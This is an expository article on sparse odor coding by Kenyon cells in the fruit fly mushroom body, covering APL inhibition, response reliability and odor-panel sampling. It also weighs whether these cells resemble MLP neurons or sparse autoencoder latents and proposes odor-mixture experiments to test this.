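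| Threshold | Patterns that make the cell fire | Firing rate if inputs are active for 30% of odors | Firing rate if inputs are active for 59% of odors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 91.8% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 99 | 35.3% | 89.4% |
| 4 | 64 | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 29 | 2.9% | 39.8% |
| 6 | 8 | 0.4% | 14.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.02% | 2.5% |

The last column uses a measured value. Parnas and colleagues cite experiments in which an average odor activated 59 percent of projection neurons but only 6 percent of Kenyon cells. With that much input, the idealized cell would fire for 40 percent of odors, and it would still fire too often even with a threshold of six. The comparison is rough because the 59 percent may include responses too weak or too badly timed to help a Kenyon cell reach its threshold. It still suggests that a fixed threshold may not be enough to keep Kenyon cell activity sparse.

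The problem is worse in locusts, whose Kenyon cells each receive input from about 400 of 800 projection neurons. Jortner cites measurements suggesting that a cell needs about 100 of these inputs active together to fire. In the same model, such a cell fires about 1 percent of the time if each input is active 20 percent of the time, but about half the time if each input is active 25 percent of the time. Small changes in the strength of an odor could therefore take the cells from near silence to firing almost indiscriminately, unless something else compensates.

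### Feedback from the APL neuron

Much of that adjustment comes from a single neuron in each hemisphere, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron. Kenyon cells excite it, and it inhibits them. An odor that activates more Kenyon cells therefore produces more inhibition, which silences the cells just above threshold.

In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested both halves of this loop. They gave chosen neurons either a protein that blocks their output above about 30 °C or one that activates them when warmed. They measured the neurons' activity from the brightness of a calcium-sensitive fluorescent protein.

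Blocking the Kenyon cells' output greatly increased their responses to odors, as expected if that output normally inhibits them. Projection neurons' responses did not increase, so the inhibition acts within the mushroom body and not earlier in the pathway. Activating the Kenyon cells also activated APL, and blocking their output eliminated APL's response to odors. Activating APL almost completely suppressed the Kenyon cells' responses to odors, while blocking APL greatly increased them.

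When Lin and colleagues blocked only one of the three main types of Kenyon cell, responses changed little or not at all. They concluded that APL combines signals from all the Kenyon cells and inhibits all of them. However, *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) found that activity in one part of APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more strongly than distant ones, so APL can act somewhat like several neurons. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021) found that APL also normalizes the activity that odors produce where Kenyon cells receive their inputs.

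*Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit* (2026) measured how Kenyon cells and APL responded to seven odor stimuli. The results were consistent with a simple model in which APL's response equals the Kenyon cells' response plus random noise. But after a period of artificially high Kenyon cell activity, APL responded less to a given amount of Kenyon cell activity. On its own, this change would weaken the inhibition and let the Kenyon cells fire more, even though they had just been too active.

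The circuit compensates better for too much inhibition. When researchers activated APL for four days, the Kenyon cells became more active, partly because inhibition weakened and partly because excitation strengthened. How sparsely Kenyon cells fire therefore depends on their recent history as well as their wiring.

### Sparse codes and telling odors apart

Lin and colleagues tested how the loop affects odor codes by imaging Kenyon cell bodies while flies smelled seven odors. Blocking either APL or the Kenyon cells' output made responses to each odor more widespread, which lowered population sparseness, a measure of how few cells respond to one odor. It also made the responses to different odors more correlated. They measured both effects on image pixels instead of separate cells, which avoids bias from outlining cells by hand but doesn't give the percentage of cells that responded.

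They then tested whether flies with more overlapping codes find odors harder to tell apart. The similar pair was two mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, in ratios of 1:4 and 4:1. The dissimilar pair was the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, an odor that excites receptor neurons only weakly. Each fly first chose between the two odors, then received shocks while smelling the 4:1 mixture. Five minutes later it chose again, and the researchers measured how much its time with the other odor had increased.

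The genetic method randomly placed the blocking protein in neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons, so flies in the main comparison had the same genes and went through the same procedure. During the test, the researchers did not know which flies had the protein. They dissected all 694 flies afterward to find out.

With both APL neurons blocked, flies became worse at telling the similar odors apart but did as well as the controls on the dissimilar pair. At 21 °C, when the protein has no effect, the two groups did equally well on both pairs. These results match the changes in the odor codes. Blocking APL made the codes for the two similar mixtures denser and more alike, but it did not increase the overlap between the codes for the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone. The 4:1 mixture was in both pairs and its code became denser in each, so overlap between codes seems to matter more for discrimination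 than density.

The experiment is good evidence that inhibition from APL helps flies distinguish similar odors. Flies with blocked APL performed normally with dissimilar odors, which shows that they could still smell, learn and choose. The experiment is weaker evidence that sparseness is the reason, because blocking APL also makes Kenyon cells respond more strongly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a definitive test would require activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells with different amounts of overlap, which was not possible at the time.

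According to Parnas and colleagues, giving Kenyon cells more inputs makes them respond to more odors and makes flies worse at distinguishing similar ones. In the seven-input example, adding three inputs without changing the threshold would raise the firing rate from 2.9 to 15 percent. Kenyon cells that naturally have more inputs seem to avoid some of this effect by having fewer synapses per input.

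Weaker inhibition does not always harm learning. Earlier researchers reported that flies learned better when APL produced less GABA, the chemical it uses to inhibit other cells. Lin and colleagues found that this reduction increased Kenyon cell responses only modestly and left sparseness unchanged. They suggest that somewhat stronger responses make a memory easier to retrieve, as long as the codes for different odors remain distinct.

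An extremely sparse code would have disadvantages too. If each odor activated a single Kenyon cell, 2,000 cells could represent at most 2,000 odors, and a fly would miss an odor whenever that odor's cell failed to respond. Some overlap between the sets of cells that respond to similar odors also helps flies apply what they have learned about one odor to others like it.

### Reliable and unreliable responses

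Estimates of how many Kenyon cells respond to an odor depend on how researchers treat repeated trials. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* (Srinivasan, Daste and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed earlier calcium recordings from 124 Kenyon cells in one fly as it smelled seven odors six times each. Results were similar in five other flies.

A cell counted as responding on a trial if its average signal in the 2.5 seconds from the start of the odor was more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average before the odor. It counted as reliable for an odor if it responded on more than half of the six trials (at least four), and as unreliable if it responded on one to three.

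| Type of response | Share of cells on an average trial | Share of cells over all six trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Unreliable | 7.2% | 29.0% |
| Total | 12.5% | 35.1% |

About 5 percent of Kenyon cells respond reliably to a given odor, about 12 percent respond on a single trial, and about 35 percent respond at least once in six trials. In a mushroom body with 2,000 Kenyon cells, about 250 would respond on a single trial, and roughly 100 of those would be reliable. The single-trial figure is the relevant one for a fly that smells an odor once. Averaging over trials before applying a threshold would leave mostly the reliable cells and make the code look sparser than it is on any one trial.

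Some of the unreliable responses could be noise. If a silent cell's signal varied randomly along a bell curve, it would pass the threshold by chance on 1 percent of trials, and about 6 percent of silent cells would pass at least once in six trials. That is too few to explain the 29 percent. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that a stricter threshold did not change their conclusions, and that many cells that responded only once in the early trials responded again later.

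The seven-input example suggests why unreliable cells are so common. Of the odors that make the idealized cell fire, 87 percent activate exactly five inputs, so a little extra inhibition would silence the cell. The 9.7 percent of all odors that activate four inputs could make it fire when inhibition is slightly weaker than usual. Only 0.4 percent of all odors activate six or seven inputs, which would drive the cell more reliably.

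Variation in APL's inhibition could therefore produce much of the variation between trials. In a computer model of the circuit, Srinivasan and colleagues found that plausible amounts of noise in the inhibitory loop could reproduce the measured numbers of reliable and unreliable cells. Noise in the projection neurons alone could do this only if it were about as large as their signals. A Kenyon cell combines several inputs, so independent noise in them partly averages out, whereas a fluctuation in APL affects all of its connections at once.

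Reliable cells respond more strongly than unreliable ones, and the sets of reliable cells that respond to similar odors overlap more. Across pairs of odors, the similarity of Kenyon cell responses rose with the similarity of receptor neuron responses, with a slope of 0.88 for reliable cells but only 0.05 for unreliable ones. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that reliable cells allow flies to distinguish dissimilar odors quickly, while unreliable cells help them distinguish similar odors after long training. They argue that an even sparser code would not help with similar odors, because mainly reliable cells would remain.

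This does not contradict Lin and colleagues, who made the code denser, not sparser. But low overlap between unreliable responses is weak evidence that they help distinguish odors, because such responses overlap little even across trials with the same odor. If trials are independent, a cell that responds to an odor on one trial in six has only a 1 in 36 chance of responding to it on both of two given trials. To help distinguish two odors, the cell has to respond to one more often than to the other. Even the least reliable cells were more selective than chance, which suggests that they carry some information. The evidence that long training helps comes from a model, not a test of flies' behavior.

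### The odor-panel problem

Fruit flies can encounter far more odors than researchers can test in one experiment. When researchers test only a few odors, a cell that responds to many can appear to respond to only one.

Suppose researchers test the idealized seven-input cell, which responds to 2.9 percent of odors, with seven unrelated odors. It has an 82 percent chance of responding to none of them, a 17 percent chance of responding to exactly one, and a 1.6 percent chance of responding to two or more. Among cells like this that respond at all, 91 percent would respond to a single odor in the panel. Lifetime sparseness measures how selective a cell is across odors, and these cells would score 1, the highest possible value, even though each would respond to about 29 odors in a panel of 1,000.

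The same panel makes the cell's firing rate look too high. A cell that responds to one of seven odors has a measured rate of 14 percent, about five times its true rate. Averaging over all cells, including those that never respond, removes this error but doesn't show which other odors would activate a particular cell. A cell's silence on all seven odors doesn't show that it rarely fires, because even a cell that responds to a third of all odors has about a 6 percent chance of responding to none of the seven.

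A larger panel helps, but finding every pattern that drives the cell would take an impractical number of odors. Each combination of exactly five active inputs occurs for about one odor in 840. On average, researchers would have to test about 3,000 random odors to see all 21 such combinations.

How selective a Kenyon cell appears depends on which odors are in the test panel as well as how many, because real odors do not activate random combinations of inputs. The receptor responses to isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, for example, have a correlation of 0.47. A cell could look broadly responsive when tested with similar odors but highly selective when tested with very different ones. Wiring diagrams can help researchers choose more informative panels. If they know which glomeruli supply a cell and which odors activate each glomerulus, they can test odors that should activate different combinations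 of the cell's inputs.

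## Whether Kenyon cells are better compared with neurons or with autoencoder features

An average odor activates about 6 percent of a fly's Kenyon cells. An average input activates 3.0 percent of MLP neurons in the language model T5-Base and 6.3 percent in the image classifier ViT-B16. The similarity of these figures is only weak evidence that the two kinds of layer work alike. The share of active MLP neurons ranges from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model and the threshold, and the share of active Kenyon cells about doubles when researchers count every response on a single trial. A sparse autoencoder with 2,000 latents can also be made to match the Kenyon cell figure by setting K to 120.

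Even an exact match in sparsity would not show what the units respond to, since a neuron that represents one feature can fire as often as one that represents fifty. The structure of each layer and what happens to its output are more informative.

| | Kenyon cells | MLP neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width relative to input | 13 to 1 | Often 4 to 1 | Researchers' choice, from 1 to 1 up to 256 to 1 in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries |
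| Share active | About 6% for an average odor | 3.0% in T5-Base; depends on the threshold in gated models | Researchers' choice, such as 0.024% |
| What keeps most units silent | High firing thresholds and shared inhibition from APL | Each neuron's own weights, bias and activation function | A penalty on total activity, or a top-K rule |
| Input weights | Largely random | Learned with the rest of the network | Learned afterward, from the network's activations |
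| What reads the units | 34 output neurons | Later layers, through the residual stream | The autoencoder's decoder |
| Part of the working system | Yes | Yes | No, unless researchers insert them |

The ratio of 13 to 1 comes from the roughly 150 projection neurons and 2,000 Kenyon cells that Elkahlah and colleagues report. Projection neurons from the same glomerulus carry similar signals, so counting the 51 glomeruli instead may be fairer, which gives about 39 to 1. An SAE could match either ratio because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its width is usually just a whole-number multiple of the input's width.

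### The case for latents

A typical odor activates most projection neurons but few Kenyon cells, so a dense code becomes a sparse one. An SAE similarly encodes a dense activation vector as a few active latents in a much wider layer.

Kenyon cells also compete with one another, as latents do, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron fires or stays silent regardless of how active its neighbors are. Kenyon cells inhibit one another through the APL neuron, and a top-K rule has much the same effect on latents. An L1 penalty creates competition during training, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* points out, because each latent's activity adds to the penalty and must improve the reconstruction enough to offset it. In *Insect Cyborgs*, Delahunt and Kutz (2018) represented inhibition in MothNet, their computer model of a moth's sense of smell, with something close to a top-K rule that lets only the most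 strongly driven 5 to 15 percent of the model's mushroom body neurons fire.

The third similarity is the problem to be solved, which is separating overlapping patterns. Most receptor types respond to many odorants (single odor chemicals), so the receptor patterns for different odorants overlap, much as feature directions do in superposition. *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System* treats Kenyon cells as the units that undo this overlap. In the model, a receptor responds if any of its odorants is present, approximately a logical OR. Each Kenyon cell stands for one odorant and fires only if all the receptors for that odorant are active, approximately a logical AND. This is the COMP rule from group testing, with receptors as the pooled tests and Kenyon cells as the decoder. Such a Kenyon cell would be monosemantic, as a latent is supposed to be.

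The history of sparse dictionary learning, from which SAEs descend, also favors comparing Kenyon cells with latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that the method began as a model of biological neurons. The neurons were the sparse factors that explained natural images. In work on language models, the neurons became the data and the features became the sparse factors. The comparison therefore returns to the method's original use, which treated biological neurons as sparse factors.

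Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser network with a neuron for each feature. An SAE's latents are estimates of the neurons in that hypothetical network. On the autoencoder view, the fly doesn't need to simulate the larger layer because its Kenyon cells physically form one.

### Random wiring and combinations of inputs

A Kenyon cell can represent a single odorant only if its inputs come from glomeruli that the odorant activates. Random wiring produces some cells like this. If an odorant activates 15 of the 51 glomeruli, the chance that five randomly chosen glomeruli are all among the 15 is about 0.13 percent, so two or three of 2,000 cells would qualify. But each of these cells would also respond to any other odorant that activated the same five glomeruli. If 10,000 unrelated odorants each activated 15 glomeruli, about 13 of them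 would activate those five. The cell therefore represents a combination of inputs, and the odorants that produce the combination may have nothing else in common.

Mixtures make the difference clearer. Take the idealized cell with seven inputs and a threshold of five, and suppose that each of two odorants independently activates each input with probability 0.3. The cell responds to a given odorant 2.9 percent of the time. If an input is active in the mixture whenever either odorant activates it, each input is active with probability

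1 − 0.7² = 0.51

and the cell responds to 24 percent of mixtures. In 77 percent of these cases, it responds to neither odorant alone. For example, one odorant might activate three of its inputs and the other might activate three different ones.

Inhibition from APL would reduce these responses. If it raised the cell's effective threshold to six for mixtures, the cell would respond to 6.9 percent of them, and for 53 percent of those it would still not respond to either component alone. A cell that represented one odorant would respond to a mixture only if it contained that odorant.

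*A Robust Feedforward Model* cites recordings from locusts as support for its one-odorant cells. Individual Kenyon cells detected a single odorant much better than projection neurons did, and those that responded to an odorant often responded to mixtures containing it. However, randomly wired cells with a fixed threshold would always respond to mixtures containing an odorant they respond to, because adding a second odorant can only activate more of their inputs. Cells that respond to a mixture but to neither of its components are more revealing.

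Kenyon cells would also fail a test that researchers apply to latents, which is whether the same latent reappears in a network trained from different random starting weights. The combinations of inputs to Kenyon cells differ even between the two sides of one fly's brain, so individual cells do not have fixed counterparts in other flies. But according to Parnas and colleagues, the same pairs of odors have similar codes from fly to fly, so the population of Kenyon cells represents something stable about odors.

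The autoencoder most like Kenyon cells may be the version by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues with random, fixed encoder weights. Most of its latents were hard to interpret. Learning the encoder weights does not guarantee that each unit has a single meaning either. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on images from virtual mazes, using a penalty that made the units' activities nearly uncorrelated. Most units became active in only one or two places, like place cells in the hippocampus. But their decoder weights still overlapped, which Amil and colleagues interpret as a sign that the units respond to mixtures of features.

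### What expansion does for learning

The mushroom body has to support decisions about which odors to approach or avoid, and it can do this without reconstructing its input. Theories of expansion layers explain why a wide, sparse layer makes these decisions easier to learn.

Suppose an odor is rewarding if it activates exactly one of two glomeruli. An output neuron that sums weighted inputs from the two cannot learn this rule, because each input alone has to push it above its threshold, so both together will too. Adding a cell that fires only when both glomeruli are active solves the problem. If each glomerulus has a weight of 1 and this cell has a weight of −2, the total is 1 when one glomerulus is active and 0 when both are. Kenyon cells excite output neurons, but one could have the effect of a negative weight if it connected more strongly to "avoid" neurons than to "approach" neurons.

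The third cell is useful because it responds to a combination. Parnas and colleagues describe the general principle that expansion can increase the number of dimensions needed to describe the responses to different odors. A plane in three dimensions may separate two groups of odors that no straight line can separate in two. Expansion also lets each odor activate a small share of the cells, which reduces the overlap between odors. Neither benefit requires learning at the expansion layer's inputs.

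The idealized cell shows how large the reduction in overlap can be. Suppose two odors each activate 30 percent of the glomeruli.

| Share of the first odor's glomeruli that the second also activates | Share of the first odor's Kenyon cells that the second also activates |
|---|---|
| 30% (chance) | 2.9% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 65% |

Odors that share half their glomeruli share only about a ninth of their Kenyon cells, but odors that share 90 percent of their glomeruli still share most of their Kenyon cells. This fits the observation that flies have trouble telling very similar odors apart.

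Theory also suggests that a code can be too sparse. Parnas and colleagues review studies, including Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) and Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), in which sparser activity in the expansion layer improves memory, but responses vary more between trials when fewer than about 10 percent of cells are active. Sparseness also controls a trade-off between telling odors apart and applying what the fly has learned to similar odors. The best percentage depends on noise and on the task, so there is no reason to expect it to match the best L0 for an autoencoder.

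Kenyon cells also differ from autoencoder features in how many are active relative to the number of inputs. If 6 percent of 2,000 Kenyon cells are active, that is 120 cells, more than twice the number of glomeruli. Delahunt and Kutz make the same point about their model, which has 150 to 200 active mushroom body neurons for 85 inputs, and contrast it with an autoencoder that had 100 active units for 784 inputs. An activity pattern over 51 glomeruli can always be written as a weighted sum of at most 51 directions, so a code with 120 active cells uses more than it needs, whereas an SAE is trained to describe its input with few active latents. MLP neurons are closer to latents in this respect, since T5-Base has about 92 active neurons per layer for a 768-dimensional input.

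Delahunt and Kutz list other differences. Some autoencoders need thousands of training examples per category, while the mushroom body can learn from one or a few. Autoencoders learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the total error. Their moth model uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together.

They also tested whether the moth circuit produces useful features by training MothNet on small images of handwritten digits and giving its ten outputs to standard classifiers as additional inputs. With 30 examples of each digit, a neural network with these inputs reached 79 percent accuracy, which took 100 examples of each without them. The connections into MothNet's mushroom body were random and barely changed during training, so the layer did not have to learn the features of digits to be useful. However, the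 ten outputs were trained, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of random expansion.

Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, describes a theory of memory in which it is an advantage for each unit to serve many patterns. In Sparse Distributed Memory, each neuron has a fixed address, and the memory stores a new pattern in every neuron whose address is close to it, so each neuron holds several patterns. To recall a pattern, the memory combines the contents of all the neurons near the query, and the pattern stored in most of them dominates. The theory fits the cerebellum well, and Bricken notes that the mushroom body has a similar structure. A Kenyon cell's address would be its set of inputs, and its contents would be the strengths of its output synapses.

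Bricken also built MLPs on this principle and trained them to classify images a few categories at a time. Ordinary networks tend to forget earlier categories when they learn new ones. The modified MLPs retained far more than ordinary ReLU networks. Networks with a top-K rule but none of the other modifications did poorly, so sparse firing alone was not enough to prevent forgetting.

The evidence favors comparing Kenyon cells with neurons rather than with autoencoder features. Parnas and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers call an expansion layer a hidden layer, and an MLP layer is a hidden layer. Kenyon cells and MLP neurons both causally affect the system they belong to, and both may respond to combinations of inputs that have no simple description. The Kenyon cell layer is unusual in its random input weights, its width and the strong competition between its cells. A top-K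 rule gives an MLP layer this kind of competition without turning its neurons into autoencoder features.

### Odors that seldom occur together

Elhage and colleagues argue that features can overlap more if they seldom occur together, and the same argument applies to smell. If two odorants almost never reach the fly together, they can activate many of the same receptors and the fly can still tell which one is present, as long as their activation patterns differ.

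Natural odorants are not independent, however, because a source such as a ripe fruit gives off many chemicals at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training data, no autoencoder can reliably separate them from reconstruction alone. An SAE trained on natural odors might therefore have a single latent for the smell of a fruit and none for its separate chemicals.

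Kenyon cell codes also partly reflect the natural sources of odors. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* (2023) found that the mushroom body's odor codes are structured around the relationships between odors in natural sources, whereas a randomly wired network should largely preserve the relationships already present in the receptors' responses. This supports comparing Kenyon cells with autoencoder latents, which also depend on what occurs together in the data. But the fly may not have learned this structure from experience. *Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* suggests that biases in the wiring give priority to odors that matter for survival.

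The co-occurrence argument covers only mistakes about which odors are present at the same time. The mushroom body also has to prevent mistakes in memory, because what a fly learns about one odor carries over to any odor that later activates the same Kenyon cells, even if the two never occur together. Odors that seldom occur together can therefore share receptors safely, but sharing Kenyon cells is a problem whenever the fly needs to learn different things about them.

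MLP neurons have a similar problem during training, because changing a neuron's output weights for one feature also changes its effect on every other feature it helps represent. Language models usually train on mixed data, so later examples can correct these unwanted changes. A fly may have to remember an odor after encountering it only once, which may be one reason it uses 2,000 Kenyon cells for 51 channels.

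### Sparse autoencoders and biological recordings

No published study appears to have measured Kenyon cells, MLP neurons and SAE latents in the same way, or to have fitted a sparse autoencoder to Kenyon cell recordings. The comparison therefore rests on the structure of the three systems. But researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to other brain recordings.

Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a convolutional sparse autoencoder called DUNL, which treats a neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses to events. It learns the shape of each response, called a kernel, and estimates the response's timing and strength. In dopamine neurons, it can separate activity that reflects an event's value from activity that reflects how noticeable the event is. Ba points out that people still have to label the components and asks whether these components are the true ones,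 a problem that also arises with language models.

DUNL's dictionaries are tiny compared with those for language models. *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments* (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025) fitted DUNL to signals from dopamine axons in mice exploring a box of objects. One kernel best described the signals from the lower part of the striatum, and two best described those from the upper part. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* is closer to the fly experiments because it applies DUNL to neurons in the olfactory cortex. But DUNL learned one kernel for each neuron, and the researchers supplied the times of the odor pulses. The results therefore describe how each neuron responds to a pulse over time and don't show which odor features a population represents.

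In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to the one used for language models. They took a transformer that decodes activity in the visual cortex of mice and trained a top-K autoencoder on its 64-dimensional output, with 192 latents and K = 20. The median latent responded to 40 percent of the combinations of direction and speed in a set of moving stripes, compared with 90 percent for the transformer's original coordinates. Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy at identifying the stripes from about 45 percent to just above 40 percent. However, the latents describe the transformer, which may combine signals in ways the mouse's brain does not.

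*NLDisco* is a software package that fits sparse autoencoders to neural recordings. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* reports that the package recovered the known features of an artificial dataset. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues searched artificial and biological neural data for directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons, and found evidence that brains may also use superposition. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) describes using latents from a language model to predict activity in people's brains. This shows which features of language are associated with activity in a brain region, but brain scans average over too many cells to show whether any single neuron resembles a latent.

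Fitting an SAE to Kenyon cells would treat the cells as the data to be explained, which is the role neurons have in a language model. If each cell already represented a single feature, most latents would duplicate individual cells. If the latents instead corresponded to groups of cells, the cells would look more like polysemantic neurons.

### A test with odor mixtures

A more direct test would be to record the same Kenyon cells while a fly smells single odorants and their mixtures. Eight odorants make 28 pairs, or 36 stimuli in total. Six trials of each, at two trials a minute, would take a little under two hours.

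The three kinds of unit should respond differently:

| What the cell represents | Single odorants that activate it | Mixtures that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| One odorant | One | The seven that contain it |
| Several unrelated odorants | Several | All those that contain any of them |
| A combination of inputs | None, one or several | Some that contain no odorant that activates it alone |

Cells of the first kind would support the comparison with latents. Cells that respond to a mixture but to neither component would support the random-combination account. Under that account, such cells should make up roughly half to three-quarters of the responses to mixtures in the idealized example. The exact prediction for real cells would depend on how strongly APL responds to mixtures, so researchers would also have to measure APL's response.

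The experiment needs repeated trials because Srinivasan and colleagues found that many Kenyon cells are unreliable. A cell that responds to an odorant on one trial in six has a 33 percent chance of missing it on all six trials, and could then appear to respond only to the mixture. The experiment should also include each odorant at double strength, because a mixture of two full-strength odorants contains more odor in total than either alone. *Modeling and characterization of pure and odorant mixture processing* (Lazar, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats an odorant's identity and concentration as separate quantities that are multiplied together when receptors respond.

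Researchers could then apply the same test to a language model. They would choose pairs of labeled concepts, collect texts that contain one, the other or both, and count the MLP neurons and SAE latents that respond only when both concepts are present. They would have to set the thresholds so that Kenyon cells, MLP neurons and SAE latents had the same average firing rate, since a higher threshold alone can make a unit respond only to combinations.

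Methods for comparing whole populations already exist. Lazar, Liu and Yeh (2020), in *The geometry of spatio-temporal odorant mixture encoding in the Drosophila mushroom body*, used cosine similarity to compare a model's Kenyon cell code for a mixture with its codes for the components. High similarity means the components remain identifiable, while low similarity means the mixture has its own code. Klindt and colleagues made a similar comparison in an image network, where the sum of the activations for an elephant and for a pink ball was close to the activations for a picture of both. But population measures can't replace the test of single cells, because a population can keep the components identifiable even if every cell in it is polysemantic.

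A second experiment would test whether Kenyon cells have the tuning that an autoencoder would learn. Researchers would train an SAE with 2,000 latents on the responses of the glomeruli to thousands of odors, probably using a model of the receptors, since no fly could smell so many in one session. They would also simulate 2,000 cells with random inputs, using the known biases in the wiring. For each recorded Kenyon cell, they would find the latent and the simulated cell that best matched its responses to half of the odors, then check how well each predicted its responses to the other half. The latents and simulated cells would need the same firing rates as the recorded cells. If the latents predicted the recordings better, Kenyon cells would resemble latents in what they respond to as well as in how rarely they fire. If the simulated cells did as well or better, random wiring would be enough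 to explain the cells' tuning.
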